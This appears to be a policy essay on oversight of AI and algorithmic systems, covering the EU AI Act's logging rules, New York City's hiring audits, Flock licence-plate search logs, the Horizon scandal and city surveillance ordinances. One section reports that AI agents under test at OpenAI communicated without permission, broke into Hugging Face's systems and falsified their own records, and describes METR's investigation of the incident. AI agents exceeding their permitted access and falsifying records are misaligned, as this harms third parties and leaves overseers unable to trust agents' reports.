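Some federal politicians want a similar limit on state AI laws in general. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also tied some federal broadband funding to whether states had laws the administration considered too burdensome, and it singled out Colorado's 2024 act for criticism.

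An executive order can't repeal a state law, so states can keep enforcing their laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. In late November 2026, Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) identified a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, rather than an act of Congress, as the remaining threat to Colorado's new act.

xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the final rules, or until 17 December, to ask a federal court in Colorado to block the act. Under an order in that case, the Attorney General can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. The act could therefore take effect on 1 January while he still has to wait. Applicants can't sue under the act themselves, so during that time nobody could make a company give them the review it promises.

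## Whether logs and audits are complete, read and acted on

Even when nobody can force a company to review a decision, its records may later show how it made the decision. The EU's AI Act requires records for high-risk systems, New York City requires audits of some hiring software, and American police forces log their searches of licence-plate cameras. The American cases show who reads such records and what happens next.

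### What the AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify most of what logs must contain. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on street cameras. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. An auditor could use these fields to look for false matches, but not to count the people the system failed to recognise, because the minimum fields don't cover searches without a match.

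Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, according to *Right to History* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows the same minimum for deployers, in paragraph 6. Deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control", so if the benefits software runs on the developer's servers, the agency may hold no logs.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. If an agency refuses a claimant's benefit in January, her case may not reach a tribunal until September, and the agency could have deleted the log in July. She could argue that the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for benefits should allow for appeals. Other laws can set a different period, and data protection law may favour a shorter one. Colorado's new act, by comparison, requires companies to keep proof of compliance for three years.

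ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* requires a provider to give regulators access to the logs if they make a reasoned request, and regulators must keep what they learn confidential. These articles don't give claimants or journalists access. A claimant could use the GDPR to ask for her own data, but she would also need the other irregular-income claims to see that the forecasts were wrong for the whole group.

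None of these articles expressly requires anyone to read the log. Article 26(5) comes closest, because it requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions only require the agency to check that the software is running, it could comply without ever comparing error rates. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. This gives agencies an incentive not to open their logs, since doing so could give them reason to think the system presents a risk.

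Researchers disagree about how much the EU AI Act's logging duty requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because they don't record how people used their oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may meet part of the duty, but argues that it can still fail to show that the effective oversight required by Article 14 was possible. The second reading fits the text better, because Article 12 mentions the people who checked a result only in its rules for biometric systems.

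Providers also have to settle many practical questions themselves. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns some of them into a checklist for hiring software, including how detailed the logs are, who can export them and whether tampering triggers an alarm. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) adds that investigators need proof of which version of a model was running, and that the Act doesn't yet define how to provide it.

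The Act's high-risk duties, including logging, don't become compulsory for hiring or benefits until December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Evidence on whether anyone reads and acts on records therefore has to come from elsewhere.

### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to hire or promote people must have it independently audited every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

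The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't require them to improve it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The study took place about five months after the law took effect, so some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. The researchers couldn't say how many of the 373 employers for which the students found no audit report had broken the law.

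The difficulty came from the definition of the software that the law covers. Under the city's rules, an employer needs an audit only if it does one of three things with the software's score or ranking:

1. It relies on the output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
3. It uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each described its own hiring process. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that description. If an employer has published nothing, it may have no such software, it may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or it may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning the public can't tell whether an employer is complying.

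In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer said that several clients had put their audits aside after the final rules of April 2023 changed the definition of the tools covered, because they believed people were involved enough in their decisions. Some may have been right, but research on automation bias gives reason to doubt an employer's own account of how much weight its recruiters give a tool's score. Examining the employer's records could test that account, but an employer that says its recruiters are involved enough avoids the audit.

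Employers also had reasons to keep bad results private. Publishing a poor ratio would give evidence to the people most likely to sue them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may be because the software was fair or because employers with worse results withheld them.

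The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

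*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT company, gives the audit's main counts. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city reached the right place.

These numbers show two separate failures. The department missed problems in material it had already looked at, which better training could help fix. It also waited for complaints from people who often didn't know software had assessed them. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing.

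Timko and Schmidt say that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But answering complaints properly won't settle which employers need an audit. The department wrote the definition, so it could narrow employers' discretion by requiring those that claim an exemption to file a short explanation. The filings would at least give it a list of employers to check.

### Who read the licence-plate logs

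Journalists and residents did much of the reading of police search logs from Flock Safety, whose cameras use AI to record the licence plates, make and colour of passing cars. The magazine Reason puts the number of cameras at over 40,000. Police can search other towns' cameras as well as their own, and they have to enter a reason for each search, which the system logs.

In 2025, the news site 404 Media used a public-records request to obtain the log of searches that had included Flock licence-plate cameras in Danville, Illinois. *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that officers across the country had entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking local police. The magazine *Reason* counts more than 4,000 immigration-related searches between June 2024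 and early May 2025, although Illinois law prohibits using licence-plate data for immigration enforcement.

Other requests produced similar findings. In Denver, the mayor's administration had repeatedly said the city shared no data with ICE. The ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, obtained incomplete and heavily redacted logs that still showed many searches on ICE's behalf. City council members had been asking to see those logs since April 2025, when the police brought them an extension of Flock's contract.

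Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025) reports that the local news outlet found immigration searches in the Atlanta police's own log. When the outlet asked about two of the reasons recorded for those searches, the police replied that a search for both had found nothing. The outlet had misquoted one of the reasons, but that doesn't explain why the police did not find the other.

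Officers enter the reasons in these logs themselves, so an officer who wants to hide an immigration search can write "investigation". A search of many towns' cameras can also appear in each town's log, so adding the logs together would count that search many times. The 4,000 searches are strong evidence that officers used Danville's cameras for immigration enforcement, but they can't show how often officers did so under another label.

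The exposure led some communities to suspend or end their use of the cameras, according to 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*. Flock removed several states from its national search tool and agreed to filter searches of cameras in Oregon. 404 Media also reported that members of Congress opened an investigation after the logs also showed a search with the reason "had an abortion, search for female".

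Flock also made the logs less informative. Van Pelt's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* quotes an email in which a Flock vice-president, citing the growing number of records requests, suggested that police temporarily turn off national sharing and promised new redaction tools. In HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, a police officer explains that since 11 December 2025 the logs of searches by outside agencies have left out officers' names and licence plates. Flock also replaced the free-text reason with a list of approved choices. Van Pelt runs HaveIBeenFlocked and campaigns against the company, but he quotes these messages directly.

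Flock had a real privacy problem to solve. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that several police departments released logs without removing licence plates. Van Pelt's site had collected data on more than 2.3 million plates, some of them from active investigations. Flock complained to the site's hosting companies and said the site endangered the public and police officers.

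Flock could have protected people's privacy by replacing each name and plate in the log with a fixed code instead of removing them. Without any names or plates, a reader can't see that one officer searched for the same car every night, which might mean that he was following a former partner. With codes, a reader could still see the repetition, and an independent auditor could check the originals. Flock already uses similar codes for officers in the summaries that some police departments publish, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*.

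Publicity led some police departments to change their sharing settings, but each department still had to check its own. The department that explained the December change had also reviewed its sharing and cut off all out-of-state access. But 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that a later log from Ball State University in Indiana listed 38 searches by Florida's wildlife police for "immigration".

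### The Post Office's Horizon system

Residents could learn about the Flock searches because public-records laws applied to the police. The people who ran Britain's local post offices had no comparable access to the records in Horizon, the accounting system the Post Office introduced in 1999. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it and held the detailed record of transactions.

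When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed manager of the branch. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office had brought most of those cases itself.

English law made these cases harder to defend. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless someone produces evidence that it doesn't. The presumption saves time when nobody has reason to doubt a record. But a sub-postmaster who suspected Horizon needed its fault records to challenge the presumption, and Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled those records.

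The Post Office and Fujitsu knew of faults in the Horizon accounting system that defendants didn't know about. In 2010, staff from both organisations discussed an error that had affected about 60 branches. They warned in the meeting notes that it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. That autumn, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data from the system.

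The evidence came out after more than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the early version of the system was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch data without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed hundreds more.

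A hash chain would not have prevented this, because it would preserve a false shortfall just as it would a real one. The sub-postmasters needed access to the fault reports, and a court that required the Post Office to prove its figures once a defendant raised a credible doubt. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

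A claimant who disputes an AI system's forecast could face the same difficulty. Article 12 of the AI Act makes a log more likely to exist, but it doesn't address whether a court should accept the log as accurate.

### Investigating OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks communicated without permission, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and falsified parts of their own records. OpenAI then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the state of the records with unusual openness.

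The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, which could have missed agents whose part looked harmless. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a wider set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. It also supplied a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

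METR then tested how complete the new set was by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because most transcripts lacked some of the agent's actions, METR thinks it had a little over 90% of that activity. Like Dai and colleagues, METR used a second record to find gaps in the first.

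| Question | What the records allowed |
|---|---|
| What happened, and in what order? | A detailed account of the main events, with estimated times for individual actions |
| Why did the agents act as they did? | Their written reasoning, for the agents in the set |
| Had anyone altered the transcripts? | METR found false entries in about 7%, all small and easy to spot, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones |
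| Had anyone altered the message board? | Probably not, but the copy dated from a week after the period under study |
| Was the behaviour part of a wider pattern? | No answer, because the agreed questions didn't cover it |
| Did OpenAI fix the causes? | No answer, for the same reason |

The records were also too long for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. One million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65,000 hours to read, or more than 35 years of full-time work.

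METR therefore relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that these readers made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One of them missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. METR saw no sign that the readers had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie.

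OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the removals marked in the report, one of which concerns how the main model was trained and used. METR could not run that model, and it had to ask OpenAI for data because it had no direct access to the company's systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents.

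METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000, to carry out the analysis. METR says that while drafting and negotiating redactions, it kept in mind that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. It stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to trust them. But banning fees can't remove the pressure on an investigator who needs companies to invite it back.

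### Audit duties for frontier developers

Under SB 315, Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls.

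Under the rules described in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which Brundage and colleagues wanted to avoid. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

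The rules on access are stronger. According to Wilson Sonsini, developers must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents they publish in redacted form. An auditor in Illinois could therefore cite the law where METR had to negotiate for its data, though the developer might still dispute what was reasonably necessary.

| | Local Law 144 | METR at OpenAI | Illinois SB 315 |
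|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Employer hires an auditor with no financial stake | OpenAI invited METR, which took no fee but used free credits | Developer hires an auditor, whose fee can't depend on the result |
| Access | Often no access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software | Records that OpenAI supplied, but not the main model | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted |
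| Publication | Results on the employer's website | Report, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Summary and redacted report |
| Consequences | Fines for failing to publish, none for a poor ratio | None that bind OpenAI | Findings and recommendations, with enforcement left to the state |

Developers have 30 days to publish the summary and redacted report, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Redaction can protect trade secrets and security details, but readers will have to trust that the developer hasn't used it to hide embarrassing findings. It would be useful for these reports to include a statement like METR's about what OpenAI had removed.

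The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that it checks developers against documents they write themselves, so the law makes their promises harder to break but no more demanding. DLA Piper (2026) says that the auditor reports on compliance with the part of the law about frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. If a developer promises to run ten tests before releasing a model, the auditor can check that it ran them, but a developer that promised only two would find it easier to pass.

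Illinois should find the companies it regulates more easily than New York City does, because few companies build models at this scale and most are well known. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that employees will be able to report problems anonymously, with monthly updates on what the developer has done about them. An employee could tell the company about a missing record that an auditor would not think to request.

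Neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The California Assembly passed a separate bill, AB 1405, in 2025. Under that version, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report auditors' misconduct to it. Such a registry could make it harder for careless auditors to keep finding clients, but it can't make developers hire auditors, give them access or act on their findings.

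The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for companies to hire an auditor. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It applies nationwide and didn't have to wait until 2028. But it has no legal force, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could ignore them or end the audits without breaking any law.

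## Whether communities with a say in law can refuse a system

A city council that dislikes an audit's findings can stop the use of the audited system if the law gives it that power. More than 20 American cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances, most of which let elected councillors approve or refuse the technology their police want to use. The Cambridge ordinance that Green took as a model is one of these. In Germany, employees have a comparable power over workplace monitoring through the works councils they elect.

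According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, most of the American ordinances require an impact report and a use policy for each new technology. Almost all require an elected body to approve the purchase, and several let people sue over violations.

### How Oakland's ordinance works

Oakland, California, passed its ordinance in 2018. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* sets out the procedure after later changes.

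1. The department that wants a technology writes an impact report. It covers the purpose, the cost, the risks to civil rights, the alternatives the department considered and the experience of other places.
2. The department also proposes a use policy, which sets out who may use the data, for what, how long the city keeps it and who else can see it. The policy is legally enforceable.
3. The Privacy Advisory Commission, made up mostly of members who each represent a council district, discusses both documents in public. It recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the council without one.
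4. The council votes at a public meeting. It can approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
5. Every year, the department reports on how it used the technology, with whom it shared data and what went wrong. The commission gives its advice again, and the council reconsiders its decision. If the council changes its mind about the costs and benefits, the city has to stop using the technology.

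The councillors have the right to decide, and the commission only advises them. Arnstein would have placed this arrangement on her "placation" rung. But the councillors have to ask whether the city needs the system at all. If a benefits agency had to follow this procedure, it would have to explain in public why it couldn't deal with missed appointments in a less harmful way.

The ordinance lets police use unapproved technology if they believe in good faith that someone's life or physical safety is in danger, or at events with at least 10,000 people that could attract national attention. They must report the use to the commission afterwards and normally return the equipment within seven days. Technology that the city already used when it passed the ordinance could stay in use until the council voted on it.

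Anyone can ask a court to enforce Oakland's ordinance or a use policy. A person whose data the city used in violation of either can claim at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater, and the city pays her legal fees if she wins. In Colorado, by contrast, only the Attorney General can enforce the new AI act. San Diego's ordinance is weaker than Oakland's on this point. Gizmodo reported that San Diego's police obtained a cap on legal fees and an exemption for city employees working on behalf of federal agencies.

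### What Oakland refused and approved

Oakland's clearest refusals are bans. All eight councillors voted for amendments that prohibit predictive policing software and extend an earlier ban on face recognition to other ways of identifying people from a distance. According to the amendments, predictive software relies on arrest data, which can reflect racist policing. A department can't get around these bans by writing a better use policy, because only a change in the law would lift them.

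The council was more receptive to licence-plate cameras. In October 2025, the commission voted 4–2 against a police plan for a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety. The contract covered 290 plate readers, 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom, and a link to privately owned cameras. A council committee then split 2–2, and KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate* reported that the plan had failed. But another committee put it on the full council's agenda, and in December the council approved it 7–1.

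According to Piedmont Exedra, the councillors added stronger limits on sharing data outside California and scheduled five independent audits over the two years. The commission's objections may have helped produce these conditions, but they didn't stop the plan.

Eight months later, the city still hadn't signed the contract. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local journalist who follows the council said the police had confirmed this to him and that nobody seemed to know why. The new cameras never arrived, but the existing ones stayed in use. He suspected the city was relying on an older agreement with the California Highway Patrol, the state police force, which manages those cameras, according to KTVU. The council's vote had allowed officials to sign the contract but hadn't required them to, and the missing signature blocked only the expansion.

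Residents have learned things from the annual reports that they could hardly have learned otherwise. The journalist learned from the 2025 report that the cameras had recorded about 638 million passing license plates and that dozens of other agencies had access to the data.

The police report on CrimeTracer, a search engine for police records, also came late. It covers 2024, when police made 204,750 searches with the tool. The report is dated 12 May 2025, after the spring deadline, and was on the agenda for the commission's meeting of 6 November. The ordinance allows only one extension, of up to 60 days. According to the report, included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025), nobody audited CrimeTracer internally in 2024, and the system keeps no statistics on who viewed the data it shares. Two of the commission's nine seats were vacant at the time. The commission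 could still recommend that the police stop using the tool, but it had little evidence to base that recommendation on.

Other cities have also fallen behind. San Diego gave its departments one year to get approval for the technology they already had. They identified hundreds of items, but none had reached the council when the year was nearly over, so the council extended the deadline to September 2026, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023). In San Francisco, 31 technologies already in use when the city passed its law in 2019 still had no approved policy six years later, according to the San Francisco Office of the Controller's *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025). The Controller partly blames the law for treating every technology alike, which means staff may spend as much effort on low-risk tools as on intrusive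 ones.

Residents have also gone to court. Secure Justice, a privacy group, sued Oakland in 2021 over its sharing of licence-plate data and settled in 2024. In November 2025, it sued again, claiming that the city had broken the settlement from the start and that the logs showed "millions of searches by external agencies". Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) sets out these claims, which the city had not yet answered. If they are true, residents can sue and win a settlement without changing what the police do.

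In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) offer a wider explanation for such failures, based on 22 public documents about the child-welfare score in Allegheny County, police cameras in Detroit, and Oakland's surveillance ordinance. They argue that agencies record participation in forms they can process, such as attendance figures and coded comments, and that demands not to use a system at all tend to get lost. They see Oakland as a partial exception, although local organisers recognised at once that police could use the emergency clause to avoid the rules.

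The theory fits Oakland's Flock vote only loosely, because the commission's objection did reach the council. The ordinance requires the council to consider it, and seven councillors did so and disagreed.

### How San Diego changed its mind

San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022. The following year, its privacy advisory board advised against putting cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights. The council approved the plate readers anyway, by 6–3, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). In December 2025, the council reviewed 54 policies for police technology in one meeting and approved them all. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reports that 52 passed unanimously, while the plate readers passed 5–3 after hundreds of people spoke, most of them against.

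In June 2026, opponents tried to end the programme through the city budget. They proposed using about $2 million from the plate readers to restore funding for libraries and recreation centres. Five of the nine council members resisted. One of them, Raul Campillo, called the choice between children and cameras a "false comparison", according to KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026).

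Two of the cameras' supporters then changed sides. In October, Stephen Whitburn said the plate readers had helped solve crimes but were frightening immigrant families, who worried that federal agents would use the data. With him, the opponents had five votes, a majority. But the mayor supported the cameras and could veto the council's decision, and the council needed six votes to override him, according to KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026).

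The sixth came in November, after the news site Voice of San Diego reported on an internal police investigation. Officers had used the plate readers to follow the cars of a colleague and a domestic violence victim they suspected he was having a sexual relationship with. She wasn't suspected of any crime. Campillo withdrew his support, and the mayor announced that he wouldn't use his veto. On 16 November, the council voted unanimously to withdraw the police's permission to use plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to end the use of the streetlight cameras.

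KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* also reports lawsuits over mistaken identifications, one by two men who say police wrongly arrested them and another by a man whom police shot. Courts haven't yet ruled on these claims. Politics also mattered. In a council election that autumn, a supporter of one candidate sent leaflets falsely calling the other candidate pro-Flock, presumably because he expected the label to lose her votes. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because so many things were changing at once, but Campillo gave the internal investigation as his reason.

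The police denied any misuse and said that they audited all searches every week. Both statements may be true, because if a department thinks it is allowed to track an officer and his acquaintances, its auditors will pass a search that does so. The councillors objected to the purpose of the tracking, which they hadn't known about when they approved the technology. One of them asked the police chief why nobody had told the council that police could track people who weren't suspected of a crime, and he said he didn't know.

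The ordinance made the refusal easier. It gave the council an annual vote on whether police could use the technology, so opponents no longer had to argue for libraries over cameras, and the council president could hold the vote before December. But the council had approved the technology in the same annual review 11 months earlier. News reports, lawsuits and fear of federal agents seem to have persuaded it to refuse this time.

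The decision covers plate readers from any company, so police can't simply switch suppliers the way Reno, Nevada, did when it replaced Flock with Axon. But the cameras will stay on their poles until the city and Flock agree on how to take them down, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). That evening, the council also renewed permission for dozens of other police technologies.

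### Five other cities

In most of the other cities that acted in 2026, the approval procedure came after the decision to stop using Flock's cameras.

| City | What it decided | Role of an approval procedure |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, California | To withdraw permission for all plate readers | Already existed, with a yearly vote |
| Bloomington, Indiana | To ban plate readers and cameras whose footage others could see | None, and a sponsor of the ban thinks the city needs one |
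| Quincy, Massachusetts | To require a public hearing before the city hires a new surveillance company | Created after the mayor had dropped Flock |
| Alexandria, Virginia | To require the council's approval for police surveillance technology | Created after the city had switched off its 61 readers |
| San Jose, California | To keep its readers under tighter limits | None needed, as the council changed the rules directly |
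| Pflugerville, Texas | To have residents review new technology and the council approve high-risk systems | Created after the city had cancelled its Flock contract |

In April, Bloomington's mayor announced that the city would not renew its contract for 11 license plate readers. The city council later voted unanimously to ban the readers. The ban, which still needed the mayor's signature, also covered four downtown cameras and would prevent a later mayor from unilaterally bringing the readers back. Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* quotes one of the sponsors, who described the ban as protection against a federal government that had violated people's rights.

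In Quincy, the mayor also gave up Flock's plate readers himself, but then vetoed the council's ordinance on future systems. The council overrode the veto, which required six votes (Boston 25 News, 2026). The dispute had apparently shifted from the cameras to who would control the next purchase. With a hearing alone, residents would only be consulted. The police chief still hopes the city will approve another company's plate readers.

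Alexandria's rules give the council more control. FOX 5 DC's *Alexandria leaders moves forward with new rules for oversight of police surveillance* says that police must publish an impact report at least 45 days before a public hearing and disclose whether the technology uses AI. The council can then approve the technology for up to five years. The time limit matters because San Diego's reversal depended on the question coming back to the council. Alexandria's police must report every year, but a council that wanted to end a programme early might not have a vote scheduled.

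Pflugerville's SAFE Act covers AI across the city government, not only police technology. The council appoints a commission of residents, which reviews proposed systems and makes recommendations. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*, the act also bars AI from replacing human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about permits or access to city services. A faulty benefits system would therefore face two checks, approval by elected councillors and human review of its decisions. The city had 90 days to set up the commission, so there is no record yet of what it can achieve.

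San Jose's councillors voted unanimously to keep the city's 474 license plate readers. They cut how long police can store the data from a year to 30 days and banned the readers from recording vehicles at places of worship and reproductive health clinics. CBS News' *San Jose police changes its automated license plate reader policy* reported that the police had proposed these limits themselves. That may have helped the council avoid choosing between the police and their critics. A lawsuit would go further by requiring police to get a warrant before they search the data, but KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit* reports that a judge has tentatively sided with the city.

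Other councils kept their cameras despite loud opposition. In Costa Mesa, California, nearly 75 people spoke against Flock and one former police chief spoke for it, and the council voted 6–1 to keep the cameras while it renegotiated the contract (Los Angeles Times, *Costa Mesa will keep Flock Safety cameras, renegoiate terms of city’s contract*, 2026). Oklahoma City renewed its contract 5–3 after its police promised to store data for seven days instead of 30 and to leave Flock's national sharing platform (KGOU, *Oklahoma City Council renews license plate reader contract despite pushback*, 2026). Berkeley extended its contract for a year but refused drones and additional cameras.

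People who sit through a four-hour council meeting aren't a random sample of a city, so councillors who vote against nearly everyone in the room aren't necessarily ignoring their residents. When Hartford, Connecticut, held a hearing on a surveillance ordinance in 2018, a dozen residents came to oppose it and ask for more cameras, according to Lawfare. Some of them may have lived on streets where the police rarely came. A council vote can settle such disagreements, but it can't show what the people the cameras record most often would have decided.

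These cities aren't a representative sample either, because disputes that end in a ban attract more attention than quiet renewals. But they show that a council can refuse a system without a surveillance ordinance, and that having an ordinance doesn't make refusal likely.

### Cameras the city doesn't control

Bloomington's ban applies only to the city. The state police and Indiana University's police can keep their plate readers, so a resident who drives past the campus may still end up in a police database. San Diego's police had set themselves a limit of 30 days for storing plate data, but the county sheriff and several neighbouring cities store theirs for a year.

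In Oakland, a refusal might have changed even less, because a state agency manages the existing cameras. The surrounding county also has its own arrangement with Flock, which its supervisors voted 3–2 to extend, according to KTVU's *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension*.

A city's refusal still has some effect on police elsewhere. The search logs from Danville showed that officers across the country could use one town's cameras, so each town that leaves the network reduces what the others can see. But residents who want to avoid plate readers altogether would also have to persuade the county, the state and every town they drive through to refuse them.

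### German works councils

Employees in Germany have a more direct say than the residents of these cities. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the consent of the works council, which represents employees, to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. Lawyers call this codetermination. The courts interpret "designed to" broadly, so a device counts if it can monitor employees, whatever the employer intends.

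Many AI systems meet this test because of their logs. Suppose a German insurer buys software that proposes decisions on claims and records which employee reviewed each claim and when she opened and closed it. An auditor needs these times, but a manager could use them to rank employees by speed. The works council could insist that managers see the times only when investigating a suspected failure of review. It could also ask for a minimum time per claim, though the insurer might reply that this concerns staffing rather than monitoring.

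If the two sides can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. If they can't agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one. The chair abstains from the first vote but takes part in a second if the first is tied. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement. Until then, the employer has to wait, and a works council can ask a court to stop an employer who goes ahead anyway.

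The works council can therefore delay a system and attach conditions to it, but it can't be sure of blocking it, because the insurer gets its software if the chair sides with management. By contrast, an American city council can refuse a license plate reader without having to go to arbitration with the police.

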